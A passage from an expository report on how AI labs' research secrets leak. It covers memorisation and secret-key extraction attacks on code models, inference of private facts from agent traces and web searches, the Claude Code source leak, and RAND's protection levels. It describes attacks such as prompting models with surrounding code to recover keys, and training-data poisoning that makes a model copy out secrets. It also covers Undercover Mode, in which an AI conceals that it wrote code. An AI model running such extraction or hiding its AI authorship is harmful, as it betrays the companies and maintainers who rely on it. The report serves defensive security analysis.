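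In *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, a lawyer's commentary on the study, Tishler (2026) sees no reason why the same mechanism would not apply to confidential business documents. No one has tested this, and there is at least one reason to doubt it. Liu and colleagues found that the models reproduced more of the more popular books. Well-known books have many copies and quotations online, while a confidential memo may exist in a single copy.

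### Accidental and deliberate disclosure

A model can also reveal training data to someone who isn't looking for it. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, measured this unintentional disclosure separately from malicious disclosure. They searched the code in the training data of two early OLMo models for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys (the passwords that programs use). They then gave the models ordinary programming and mathematics tasks and checked the answers for these items to measure unintentional disclosure. For malicious disclosure, they imitated an attacker who already has part of a file by giving the models the surrounding code and asking for the missing item.

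With ten attempts per prompt, the newer model revealed the missing item for 2.41 per cent of the malicious prompts, 29 per cent more often than the older one. Unintentional disclosure fell from 0.54 to 0.1 per cent. The developers had changed the source of the code and filtered it more strictly, and far fewer files contained secret keys. Yet the newer model revealed secret keys more often under the strongest form of attack. There were only a few dozen disclosures among thousands of prompts, but they show that a lab can't infer the risk from malicious prompts from the risk of unintentional disclosure, or vice versa.

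In a lab, disclosure is unintentional when a researcher asks for trial settings and receives another team's recipe. A colleague who has heard that the recipe changes the training text partway through, and keeps asking when, is closer to an attacker. Training employees to respect secrecy would help only with the colleague. Agents increase both risks because they send so many requests. Rabin and colleagues found disclosure rates of up to 0.05 per cent for a single attempt at an ordinary task. At that rate, a million requests would produce 500 disclosures, though research recipes may leak at a very different rate from phone numbers.

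### From a repeated document to a recipe mentioned once

Anthropic's document was about as easy to recover as an internal text can be, because it was long and had a recognisable name, and because Anthropic wanted Claude to learn its contents. None of this applies to the invented agent lab's recipe if the training data mentions it only once.

Even a memorized passage may be out of reach. Cooper and colleagues compared the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those of a novel that Dan Brown published after Llama's training. Passages covering 68.5 per cent of the older book were more probable than anything in the new one, which is evidence of memorization, but many were still extremely improbable. The chance that a passage with probability P appears at least once in n attempts is

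1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If P = 10⁻²¹, a 95 per cent chance of at least one success requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, these would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

These calculations concern exact wording, but a thief needs only the idea. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for training code that a model had reworded without changing what it did. They gave models the opening line of a function (a small unit of a program) and some of the code before it, and let them write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the new version on about ten inputs. The team counted the function as memorized if the outputs agreed at least 80 per cent of the time, the wording differed, and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, had failed.

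Between 0.3 and 3.4 per cent of the functions met this standard, depending on the model and the programming language. For the largest model tested, a text comparison would have missed 92 per cent of the functions that the agent's tests flagged. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the extra training may also have made the models better programmers in general, so some of these cases could be due to skill. But skill can't explain one case, in which the model reproduced the values a programmer had chosen for particular cities, inside a completely restructured program.

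Functions whose behaviour the model reproduced without copying their code had an average of 83 close relatives in the training data, meaning code with a similar purpose but different wording, compared with 14 for other functions. Four hundred agent traces about one recipe would be a similar collection of variations, and removing duplicate text, a common precaution, would leave most of them in place. The greater risk to the agent lab is therefore that a model reveals the idea in the traces, rather than any particular sentence from them.

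An idea this short can be guessed, so a model asked when to switch texts might answer "60 per cent" without having memorized it. A correct answer would therefore be weak evidence of memorization, and a thief could not tell it from a wrong one without testing it. That protects the lab only partly, since a thief with enough chips could test the model's ten most likely answers in small runs.

An experiment could settle how much of this applies to research secrets. Meeus and colleagues propose functional "canaries", pieces of program logic planted in the training data to see whether they come out again. A lab could do the same with recipes. It would invent several hundred, each with three settings drawn at random from twenty possible values, so that a lucky guess at all three would succeed once in 8,000 tries. It would then plant each recipe in ordinary agent traces once, ten times, a hundred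 times or not at all, repeating the wording for some and varying it for others, and train an internal model on the result. People who did not know the recipes would question the model, some asking for them directly and others asking only for help with a trial run. The lab would repeat the questions after a harmless round of fine-tuning. For a recipe planted m times, the leak is

L(m) = P(all three settings recovered | m mentions) − P(all three settings recovered | no mentions)

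Scoring the settings instead of the sentences would catch a recipe however it was worded. If L(1) stayed near zero after fine-tuning and 100,000 attempts, a lab could worry much less about stray mentions in its training data and concentrate on recipes that recur. If L(10) were high, removing the obvious folders would not be enough, and the lab would have to restrict who can use the model.

A real recipe fits with the experiments and code around it, which may make it easier for a model to learn than an invented one, so the lab should include a few genuine techniques that it no longer needs to protect. It should also use a model of the size it deploys. Meeus and colleagues found more memorization in a model with 32 billion weights than in one with 7 billion, and a lab's research models may be far larger.

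## An experiment in reading a company's know-how from its AI logs

Someone who has a lab's traces can look for its secrets by reading them or having a model read them. Getting secrets out of an internal model is harder, because the model must have memorized them and the person must find the right question. In July 2026 Origin, a company that makes software for recording what AI agents do on employees' computers, tested how much a reader would learn from traces of its own sessions with AI assistants. Origin's *How Much ‘Alpha’ Lives in Your AI Traces?* describes the experiment.

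Investors use "alpha" to mean an edge over the market. Origin used the word for private knowledge that a company applies repeatedly and that changes what it does. A private rule for choosing which machines get a software update first would count, but the fact that the company programs in Python would not.

### Five views of the same 200 sessions

Between 20 June and 19 July, Origin recorded about 44,000 prompts in 2,400 sessions. A fixed procedure picked 200 sessions with about 4,000 prompts, balanced by date, user, topic and AI provider. The experimenter set the rules for sampling, extraction and scoring before opening any prompt, to avoid designing the test around an interesting conversation.

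The reader was GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones had surpassed. It had no web access and saw none of Origin's code or documents. It read the sessions in batches and wrote short claims about how Origin operates, citing the sessions that supported each claim and estimating whether the fact was public. It could also make no claims. A fresh run of the model then merged the claims and removed duplicates without seeing the sessions. Finally, a separate step compared each claim with internal evidence and labelled it correct, partially correct, unsupported or wrong.

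Origin did this five times with the same sessions in the same order, adding one layer of detail each time. The first layer was metadata, such as a pseudonym for the user, the number of prompts and the main topic. The last was a record of the programs and files in use on the computer around the time of the session.

| What the model could read | Private claims verified | Accuracy when it marked a claim as non-public |
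|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0 of 0 | n/a |
| + prompts | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| + the assistant's replies | 6 of 8 | 71% |
| + tool calls | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| + program and file activity | 10 of 12 | 91% |

A claim counts as verified here if it was true and unknown outside the company. One verified claim was that customers' real names never appear in Origin's code repository and that internal tracking numbers never appear in text shown to users. Origin has this rule and had never published it.

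The prompts alone revealed seven private rules. Adding the replies and tool calls did not reveal any more, but a larger share of the claims were correct. Origin's explanation is that prompts record what people wanted, including plans they later dropped, while replies and tool calls record what happened.

From the first five sessions, the model recovered three private rules using prompts and five using the full record. One of the five correctly described how Origin's analytics software estimates the cost of a query. With forty times as many sessions, the model recovered only seven rules using prompts and ten using the full record, so later sessions each added far less on average than the first five.

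Origin then gave a fresh model only the description of one recovered rule, with no access to the source code. The rule sorts machines into stable groups so that a 10 per cent pilot can grow without reshuffling them. The model wrote a Python program that passed all four hidden tests and matched Origin's real group assignments, though it missed one edge case.

These results come from one software company studying itself, and a model helped with the scoring. The company also has a commercial interest in finding that traces are valuable, since Origin's *Endpoint AI observability* advertises a product that records agents' sessions and picks out those worth a closer look.

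The counts are small too. If prompts and full records were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap as wide as 7 of 12 against 10 of 12 in more than a third of such experiments. Nobody listed all of Origin's private rules beforehand, so ten could be most of them or very few. The experiment also didn't properly test how often the model could be right by guessing. One claim was that Origin releases software in phases and watches for problems before going further, which a model might say of any careful software company. The metadata condition doesn't provide that test, because the model made no guesses in it.

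Researchers with no logging product to sell have found something similar using much less text. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which combined invented companies' private documents with public web pages. A second model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to infer the private facts. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's growth in online traffic and then uses the figure 15 per cent in a search for something else, from which the second model can infer the growth rate. When a small Qwen model did the research, the second model got at least part of a private fact right in 34.0 per cent of cases. Training the agent to avoid such leaks reduced this to 6.5 per cent.

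### How tacit knowledge gets into a trace

Colleagues leave much unsaid because they share years of experience. An agent usually starts without that experience, so a researcher has to type out the goal, what counts as success and what to avoid. A correction such as "Ignore the first thousand steps, the error always jumps there" can reveal even more, because a team may have followed that rule of thumb for years without writing it down. The agent then adds to the log the commands it ran, the results and its own account of what went wrong.

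When agents do the research, the biggest change is in how failures are recorded. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, notes that scientists get little credit for writing up what did not work, so the knowledge survives informally inside laboratories. Agents don't need credit, and Wang had one agent turn each of another agent's failed attempts into a short record of what it tried, what happened, why, and what to try instead. *AgentX* (2026) describes an industrial recommendation system that does this with live experiments. It stores each failure with its root cause, and agents can search these records before proposing anything new.

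The law can also protect such records. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1985), a model for American state laws, defines trade secrets broadly enough to include the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

### The price of a dead end

In the invented agent lab, the search for the training recipe might go like this. In experiment 37, an agent switches the training text at 60 per cent without changing the size of the weight adjustments, and the error rises sharply within a few hundred steps. The agent notes that the new text produces larger gradients and suggests smaller adjustments. Experiment 38 halves the adjustments but keeps the old text, and training ends well short of the target. Experiment 212 makes both changes and works. Most of the other experiments show how far each setting can move before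 the run fails.

A rival with a very similar model could copy the final settings and ignore the rest. With a larger model or different text, however, the best switch might come at 70 per cent, and the rival would have to search for it. If each experiment costs c, and the rival needs N experiments without the traces and m with them, the traces save

S = c (N − m)

The lab's four hundred experiments cost $800,000, at $2,000 each. If the notes on failed runs let the rival adapt the recipe in twenty experiments, the rival saves $760,000 and most of the two weeks.

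Real searches can contain just as many dead ends. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, one for every 35 attempts. The changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11 per cent. A thief would therefore have gained a lot from the list of 20 alone.

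For whole companies, exploration costs far more than the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, compared with 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and other research. If companies behind the frontier can skip much of this by learning what worked for others, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. Only MiniMax fits that prediction, so the saving is plausible but unproven.

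### From stolen traces to working methods

Companies are already developing methods to reuse their own agents' traces, and a thief could use the same methods. In *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted 200 spreadsheet problems. A model read each trace separately and proposed an edit to a written guide, then merged the edits, favouring those that recurred. Turning the traces into a guide took about three minutes.

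One company's traces often helped another company's model, which is what matters most to a thief. Guides written from Qwen models' traces helped models from Google and OpenAI. The biggest gain in the study was between two Qwen models, where a guide written from the smaller model's traces raised the larger one's accuracy on questions about tables by 57.65 percentage points. Some combinations made performance worse. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, went beyond written guides and compiled successful traces into programs that an agent can call.

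Wang's results suggest that records of failure are worth stealing too. Agents first built a bank of 58 records, 43 of them about failures, while simulating several kinds of waves. Other agents then tried three new problems. They solved none without the bank, one with only the records of success, and all three with only the records of failure. Successful methods did not always work on a related problem, and the records of failure showed where they would fail. On a different system of equations, agents solved two of four problems with the bank and none without it. Seven problems are too few to measure the benefit. The bank is also small. If its records average about 300 tokens, as in another of Wang's tests, all 58 would total about 17,000 tokens, not much longer than the document that Weiss recovered from Claude.

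Other evidence suggests that past traces save time without improving the end result. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related machine-learning tasks, normally with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its sessions and files from earlier tasks, and another started afresh every time. To measure how early each copy found good solutions, they calculated

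U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

where B is the time allowed and r(t) is the best score reached by time t. Keeping past sessions raised U for all five agents, by between 3.0 and 21.3 points out of 100. A quarter of the way through a task, the copies with a history led by 24.0 points on average. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2, and only one agent finished with clearly better solutions.

A smaller test by the same team resembles theft more closely, because the agents received written notes on earlier tasks instead of their own sessions. Relevant notes were not reliably more useful than notes from unrelated tasks, and some very specific notes kept an agent using a weaker type of model. But these tasks were short and needed little compute, so an agent without a history could catch up by experimenting. A rival whose experiments each occupy thousands of chips for a week can't catch up so easily,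 and would probably value the head start more.

### Volume, noise and local context

A lab's traces might seem to need no extra protection, because there are too many to read, most of the content is trivial, and the rest makes sense only to insiders.

Volume is the weakest of these protections. If each of the agent lab's four hundred traces is 100,000 tokens long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,000 hours to read them all, roughly a working year. A model that costs $5 per million tokens could read them for $200. Companies already do this on a far larger scale. OpenAI used a model to monitor tens of millions of its own agents' coding sessions over five months, according to IT Brief UK.

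Noise is a more serious obstacle. One session in Origin's sample came with records of 3,406 program starts and 932 file deletions. *SkillsVote* (2026) describes agents' traces as mixtures of useful steps, corrected mistakes and redundant operations that need filtering before anyone can reuse them. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) converts raw traces into a simpler standard form before analysing them, and keeps failed runs because they complement the successful ones. Both papers automate this work, so noise makes theft harder but doesn't prevent it. Ni and colleagues' model could also open the files an agent had produced, compare them with the correct answer and test a fix, and it discarded failures it could not explain. A thief with only the text would lack those checks and so would mistake more accidents for lessons.

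Local context is the best protection for a lab's know-how. A note that a run fails "on the old cluster with the March data" means little to an outsider, and a rival with different chips might be misled by a lesson that was true only in the original lab. But context protects a technique only to the extent that the technique depends on it. Origin's model worked out private rules without a glossary or any internal documents, and a reader can understand the recipe's central idea, that the change of text and the smaller adjustments must be made together, without knowing anything about the lab's machines.

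### Keeping the logs or deleting them

Deleting every trace at the end of a session would remove most of this risk, but labs need traces to find out what their agents did. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* identified five main causes of failure by analysing logs. For example, the agents misjudged which feedback to act on, and lost track of instructions when the software condensed a long history. A finished paper would not have revealed these causes. Auditors, including any outside reviewers, and accident investigators need traces too. Origin has a commercial interest in arguing that an accident investigation without a trace starts from fragmented logs, but the claim is true.

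Safety monitoring may require less storage than it seems. About 1,000 of OpenAI's monitored conversations, fewer than one in ten thousand, triggered a moderate alert. Many of these were deliberate tests, and no real conversation triggered the most severe alert. A lab could have a model check each trace soon after the work, keep the flagged ones and delete the others within days. But if the monitor turned out to have missed a kind of misbehaviour, nobody could go back and look for it in the deleted traces.

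How much a short retention period helps depends on the intruder. If a lab keeps traces for R days and an intruder copies new ones for D days before anyone notices, the haul covers

R + D days

An intruder who stays for 30 days can copy 395 days of logs if the company keeps them for a year, but only 37 days if it keeps them for a week. Cutting retention further achieves little, because the intruder still collects new traces as they arrive. Even a single day's logs can be too much to lose. Origin averaged 80 sessions a day, which is sixteen times the number the model had read when it recovered its first private rules. Short retention better protects a long search like the agent lab's, because a thief who copies one day's logs gets only about 29 of the 400 experiments.

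Redaction, the removal of sensitive passages, works well for items with a recognisable form, such as passwords and phone numbers. It is worth doing for public logs as well as internal ones. Schneier (2026), in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, relays an August 2026 finding that session logs developers had shared publicly contained recoverable credentials and personal data. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that scanners can still miss credentials during an agent's run, when they may appear in temporary output that no one saves in a form a scanner can check. Scanners are even less likely to find a research idea, because it has no standard form.

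Disguising the numbers can fail if the disguise changes with each prompt. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, tested ways for small firms to hide their prices and costs when asking an AI service for advice. They used invented firms so that they could check the attacker's estimates. Under one method, which replaces numbers but keeps their order, an attacker who saw a single prompt estimated 25.0 per cent of profit margins to within five percentage points. After 16 linked prompts, each with a new disguise, the share was 59.4 per cent. Reusing one disguise was safer because repeated prompts showed the attacker the same altered numbers.

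The agent lab would have the same problem if it added a fresh random error to the switch point in every trace. When each value is typically off by σ, the average of n values is typically off by only

σ / √n

An error of ten percentage points hides the switch point in a single trace, but averaging over a hundred traces reduces the error to one percentage point. A fixed label such as "setting A" would reveal nothing about the number, however often it appeared.

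The lab can then keep the labelled traces and the table of real values in separate stores, each run by different people. Most engineers could debug a failed run without the table. A thief who broke into the first store would learn that the lab changes its training text and its adjustments together, but would still have to search for the settings, though that search would be much shorter than the lab's own. Split storage therefore protects secret values better than secret ideas. Splitting by type of record is less useful, since Origin's model recovered seven private rules without seeing any replies or tool calls.

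Encryption protects all these stores against someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not against an engineer, a monitoring model or an intruder with a valid login, because the system decrypts the text for all of them. It also helps with deletion if each project has its own key. The lab can destroy the key when the retention period ends, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. Only exported plain-text copies and the agents' own notes remain readable.

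## The Claude Code source leak and what released software gives away

A company can guard its traces carefully and still give away research secrets in the software it sells. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its coding agent, that accidentally let anyone download the program's source code, the version people read and edit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, puts the leak at about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files. The leak exposed the harness, which is the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do, but not the weights of any Claude model. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness, so unpublished techniques in it can be research secrets.

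### How the source got out

Programmers write Claude Code in TypeScript. Before each release, a bundler turns the files into a compact program that works the same way but is hard to read, with shortened names and no comments. The bundler can also produce a source map, a file that links each part of the compact program to the matching line of the original code. The company's engineers use it to find faults, but customers don't need it. Anthropic published version 2.1.88 on npm, a public registry from which developers download software, and that version included a 59.8-megabyte source map, according to VentureBeat (2026).

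Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the find on X before 4:30 a.m. New York time that day. Accounts differ on how the map exposed the code. *Inside Claude Code* says Shou used the map to decode the files. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the map pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. If Axios is right, Anthropic made a second mistake by letting outsiders who had the archive's address open it.

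Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual step that the team should have automated better (ITPro's *'There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated'*). Another executive, Paul Smith, linked the mistake to the product's rapid release cycle (NDTV's *Anthropic Code Claude Leak Revealed At Least 8 Unreleased Features*). An outside security researcher told Nolan that someone seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this, which is not very reassuring, because it means the normal safeguards let the file through. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

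Anthropic withdrew the release, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, developers had already made more than 40,000 copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After Anthropic filed a copyright notice, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories (project folders). Some contained no leaked code, including one described by PiunikaWeb (2026) whose owner had only proposed an edit to a file of instructions for Claude. Anthropic later narrowed the notice.

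Meanwhile a developer named Sigrid Jin used AI to rewrite the program in Python. Within hours, tens of thousands of GitHub users had bookmarked Jin's version, according to IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'*. A copyright notice is harder to use against a rewrite than against copied text, and it may be weaker still if AI wrote the original. In *When Proprietary Code Escapes*, the law firm Venable explains that code generated entirely by AI generally has no copyright in the United States, although a person's selection or editing may give it some protection. This could matter to Anthropic because Cherny had written no code by hand for eight months, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June in *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'*.

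### What competitors could learn

The leaked code contained at least eight unreleased features. Kairos kept Claude working in the background while the user was away, and Coordinator Mode let it divide a task among several agents. Anthropic had already built many of these features but switched them off in the public version.

The most useful technique in the leak may have been the design of the agent's memory, which VentureBeat describes. A short index is always in the prompt. Each line of the index is about 150 characters long and points to a file of notes on one topic, which the agent opens only when needed. The agent searches old transcripts for particular terms and never reloads them whole. It updates the index only after it has successfully saved a file, so failed attempts don't fill its memory, and it treats every note as a hint to check against the actual code. The harness runs to half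 a million lines, but a competent team could build its own version of this design from a one-paragraph description.

Comments in the code also contained test results. Version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara made false claims 29 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for version 4. A competitor couldn't compare its own model with these figures without the test, but it would learn that Anthropic's newer version did worse than an older one, which companies rarely announce.

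The list of features is an imperfect guide to Anthropic's plans. Cherny said that 90 per cent of the team's ideas never ship because they don't turn out well enough, so a rival that copied everything would mostly copy experiments that Anthropic was going to abandon. Outsiders had already worked out the design of earlier versions of Claude Code by reverse-engineering the released program, so Axios considers the roadmap the main new information.

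### Undercover Mode

The leaked code contained instructions for Claude to hide Anthropic's internal names, as early reports said. Several people who read the code independently described the feature, which is called Undercover Mode. VentureBeat quotes part of the instruction: "You are operating UNDERCOVER". The instruction forbids Claude to put internal information into commit messages, the short descriptions that programmers attach to their changes. Anthropic had already confirmed that the leaked code was its own, but it did not answer questions about the feature for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*.

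Anthropic's employees use Claude Code when they contribute to public software projects. The agent may have read the name of an unreleased model in its prompt or an internal file, and could then mention it in a public message. AkitaOnRails (2026) explains that the software adds the instruction to Claude's system message when an employee works on a public project. The mode leaves the secret in the agent's context and restricts only what the agent writes, so it works only if the model obeys. Ordinary software could search each message for known codenames before publication, but it could not search for an idea, which is also a limit of redacting traces.

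The mode also removes signs that AI wrote the code. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, found that users can force the mode on but not off. Kim wrote that hiding codenames was reasonable but that "Having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." People who run public projects may want to know which contributions came from an AI, and a rule meant to protect Anthropic's secrets denies them that information.

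According to finisky's *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, the bundler removes the whole feature from the version customers receive. The leak revealed it anyway because it exposed the original files. Undercover Mode controlled what Claude wrote in public projects and had no effect on which files Anthropic put into a package.

### Secrets in code that agents write

The invented agent lab's recipe shows how much a few lines of code can contain. An agent might write:

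`if (progress > 0.6) { text = mathAndCode; step = step / 2; }`

Above this line, the agent might add the comment "Make both changes together. Experiments 37 and 38 made only one and failed." The code contains the settings, the variable names show what they control, and the comment records two expensive failures. An automated test next to it might contain the target score. Human programmers write such comments too, but often skip them when busy. An agent can explain every line with almost no extra effort.

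After bundling, the same line might read:

`if(a>.6){b=c;d/=2}`

The comment and the names are gone, but the 0.6 and the division by two remain because the program wouldn't work the same without them. Instructions to a model are even easier to read, because the harness must send them to the model as ordinary text. A lab has no reason to put its training program into a product, but an agent that works on both could copy a useful function or comment from the training program into the product, and a reviewer would have to notice it.

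Reviewers have more and more to read. In an interview that Willison published, a member of the Claude Code team recalled reading every permission request very carefully when the tool first came out, and said that the team now leaves much more of the routine programming to Claude. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide for companies that develop software with AI, warns that once agents write the code, the delays move to planning, review, testing and release, which still run at human speed. If a team can review 100 changes a day and its agents produce 200, 3,000 changes will be unread after 30 days, unless reviewers spend half as long on each.

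The best measurements suggest that faster output need not mean more broken code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But companies usually reverse a change because it causes a visible problem. A comment that reveals a training method doesn't break anything, so this measure would miss it.

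### Rebuilding source code from a finished program

Companies have long relied on finished software being hard to read. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and discards much of what helps a person understand the program. Decompilation means working backwards from those instructions to readable source code. For a large program, this used to take so much skilled labour that few people attempted it.

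AI agents can do much of this work, and it suits them because software can check their results against the original. An agent can write source code for one small part of a program, compile it and compare the resulting instructions with the original's. It can then revise the code where the instructions differ and repeat the process thousands of times without asking a person to check the result. When all the instructions match, the rebuilt part does exactly what the original does.

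Even a perfect match doesn't recover the original names and comments. Source code with different ones can produce the same instructions, so the agent has to invent its own names and comments. Someone who rebuilt the lab's training program this way would find the 0.6 and the halved step but not the note about experiments 37 and 38. No one could have recovered Capybara's error rates from a program without comments, either. Code that runs only on the company's own servers is harder to rebuild, because an outsider sees only the answers it returns and has no instructions to compare.

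Claude Code offers some evidence of how much people can learn from a released program. After the leak, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, claimed that anyone could have found the switches for the unreleased features by asking Claude to search the released program. That is plausible for features that were in the program but switched off, though not for Undercover Mode if the bundler had removed it.

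Three months later, a researcher found that Claude Code had been adding invisible characters to some requests since April. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) reports that the marks identified users who connected through certain Chinese intermediary servers or had links to rival AI labs, and that Anthropic had not mentioned them in its release notes. According to PC Format's *Anthropic potajemnie śledził część użytkowników Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic confirmed that the marking was an experiment to prevent abuse, including the training of other models on Claude's answers, and withdrew it. The marking began after the March leak, so the researcher probably didn't need the leaked source to find it.

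### Checks before release

Venable advises companies to search every release for source maps, internal web addresses, comments, prompts, passwords and links to storage. Its lawyers point out that security reviews often look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit and overlook information the company didn't mean to publish. A program can pass all its tests and still include its own source code. Companies can automate two simple checks, one that rejects any package containing a source map and another that searches the finished program for names that should have been removed.

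The first test would have stopped version 2.1.88, and so would a check that blocked any release containing files not on a permitted list. If the map did point to an archive, restricting access to that archive would have kept the source private even after the map went out. None of these checks requires a person to read half a million lines, but they must run automatically on every release, because a check that someone has to remember can fail in the same way as the manual step Cherny described.

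Searching for forbidden names is less dependable. Anthropic's build tools reportedly already ran such a search. According to FAUN.dev, the company's own programmers had written "Capybara" in the code as a series of numbers, one for each letter, so that the search would not find it. The search would also miss the memory design, which contains no forbidden word.

Cherny said Anthropic's remedy is more automation, with Claude checking the results, according to NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*. A model could read every comment in a release and flag any that explain an unpublished method, which a search for fixed words can't do. But to recognise the method as secret, the model would need to know what the company wants to hide, so its prompts and traces would need the same protection as the secrets. A fixed rule is still more reliable than a model for detecting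 a source map.

No check can remove a technique that the product needs to run on a customer's computer. A company can move the part that uses the technique to its own servers and send back only the results, but then the product won't work offline, and customers have to send the company the material that part needs.

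## RAND's five levels of protection, applied to research agents

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments to limit who can learn secrets inside the company, since keeping secrets out of released software doesn't do this. A compartment is a group of secrets with its own access list and technical barriers. Their framework has five levels of protection, and each level from the second up separates the compartments more strictly. Many of the measures are technical, such as encryption and network monitoring, but others are rules for human staff, such as nondisclosure agreements and travel limits. A lab whose agents do much of the research has to work out which of these measures still make sense.

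### Attackers, routes and levels

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended, ten more contributed separately, and the team interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts judged which attacks each class of attacker could carry out and how well each set of defences would work. The team then compared these ratings and adjusted the levels where the defences looked too weak or needlessly strong. Nearly all the participants specialised in security and only one in AI research, so the panel knew more about how secrets leak than about how much the rules would slow research.

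The resulting catalogue lists 44 ways to obtain a secret in nine categories, from stolen passwords to bribery and tampering with suppliers' equipment. Thirty-eight of them come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. Five of the six new ones depend on people or their workplaces: former employees' memories, conversations designed to draw out a secret, surveillance from outside a building, recording devices hidden inside it, and a glance at someone's screen. The sixth is to tamper with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to somewhere the attacker can reach.

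RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time and money, and matches one level of protection to each.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | What it adds to compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know |
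| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but already has access | Named compartments, with access lists that software enforces |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on an ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys, and tracking of files derived from a secret |
| 5 | The strongest states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

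The levels are cumulative, so a lab at level 4 also follows the rules of the first three. RAND's overview mentions access lists at level 2, but its detailed appendices introduce them at level 3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a particular level. They describe the first two as mostly good ordinary practice and the third as similar to what defence contractors already do. The top two could take years to prepare and might need a government's help.

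OpenAI's "tenting", which the Financial Times reported in July 2025, is an example of compartments among people. The company limited information about a project to staff it had "read in", or formally admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that while OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry, only cleared employees could discuss it in shared offices. OpenAI said it was investing in security generally, not reacting to a particular incident (The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*).

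Codenames and project lists belong to RAND's level 3, while OpenAI's fingerprint scanners and offline computers belong to level 4, so a real company's protections may span more than one level. The tents also made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI later began giving people access to only the parts they needed. This account of OpenAI comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, but other AI companies have such rules too. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes that compartments at AI companies keep employees from learning everything their employer knows.

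### One question from Dr. Chen

RAND illustrates the levels with Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team. To decide which data to collect next, she needs to know how a secret recipe's efficiency depends on the training text.

At level 1, an employee on another team can open the training team's files and read the whole recipe. So can anyone else who can log in, including an attacker with one employee's password. At level 2, she asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary without the recipe. The only safeguard against sending too much is the team head's judgement.

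At level 3, the recipe belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, and Dr. Chen belongs to one called SUMMIT. She has signed a nondisclosure agreement that names her compartment. A researcher with access to ALPINE writes the summary and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

Level 4 requires two people in ALPINE to approve the transfer of the summary. The recipient's copy contains a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. The operating system tags any document she bases on the summary and restricts where she can send it. ALPINE and SUMMIT also use different encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files.

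At level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are allowed to know that ALPINE exists but not to see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary in a separate secure building, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then hand it over on a removable drive, which staff wipe afterwards. Nobody can belong to both compartments, and anyone who transfers between them may have to wait through a cooling-off period.

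Dr. Chen gets much the same answer at every level from 2 upwards. The higher levels mainly change how long she waits and how much an attacker would have to do to get the recipe itself.

### The same question from an agent

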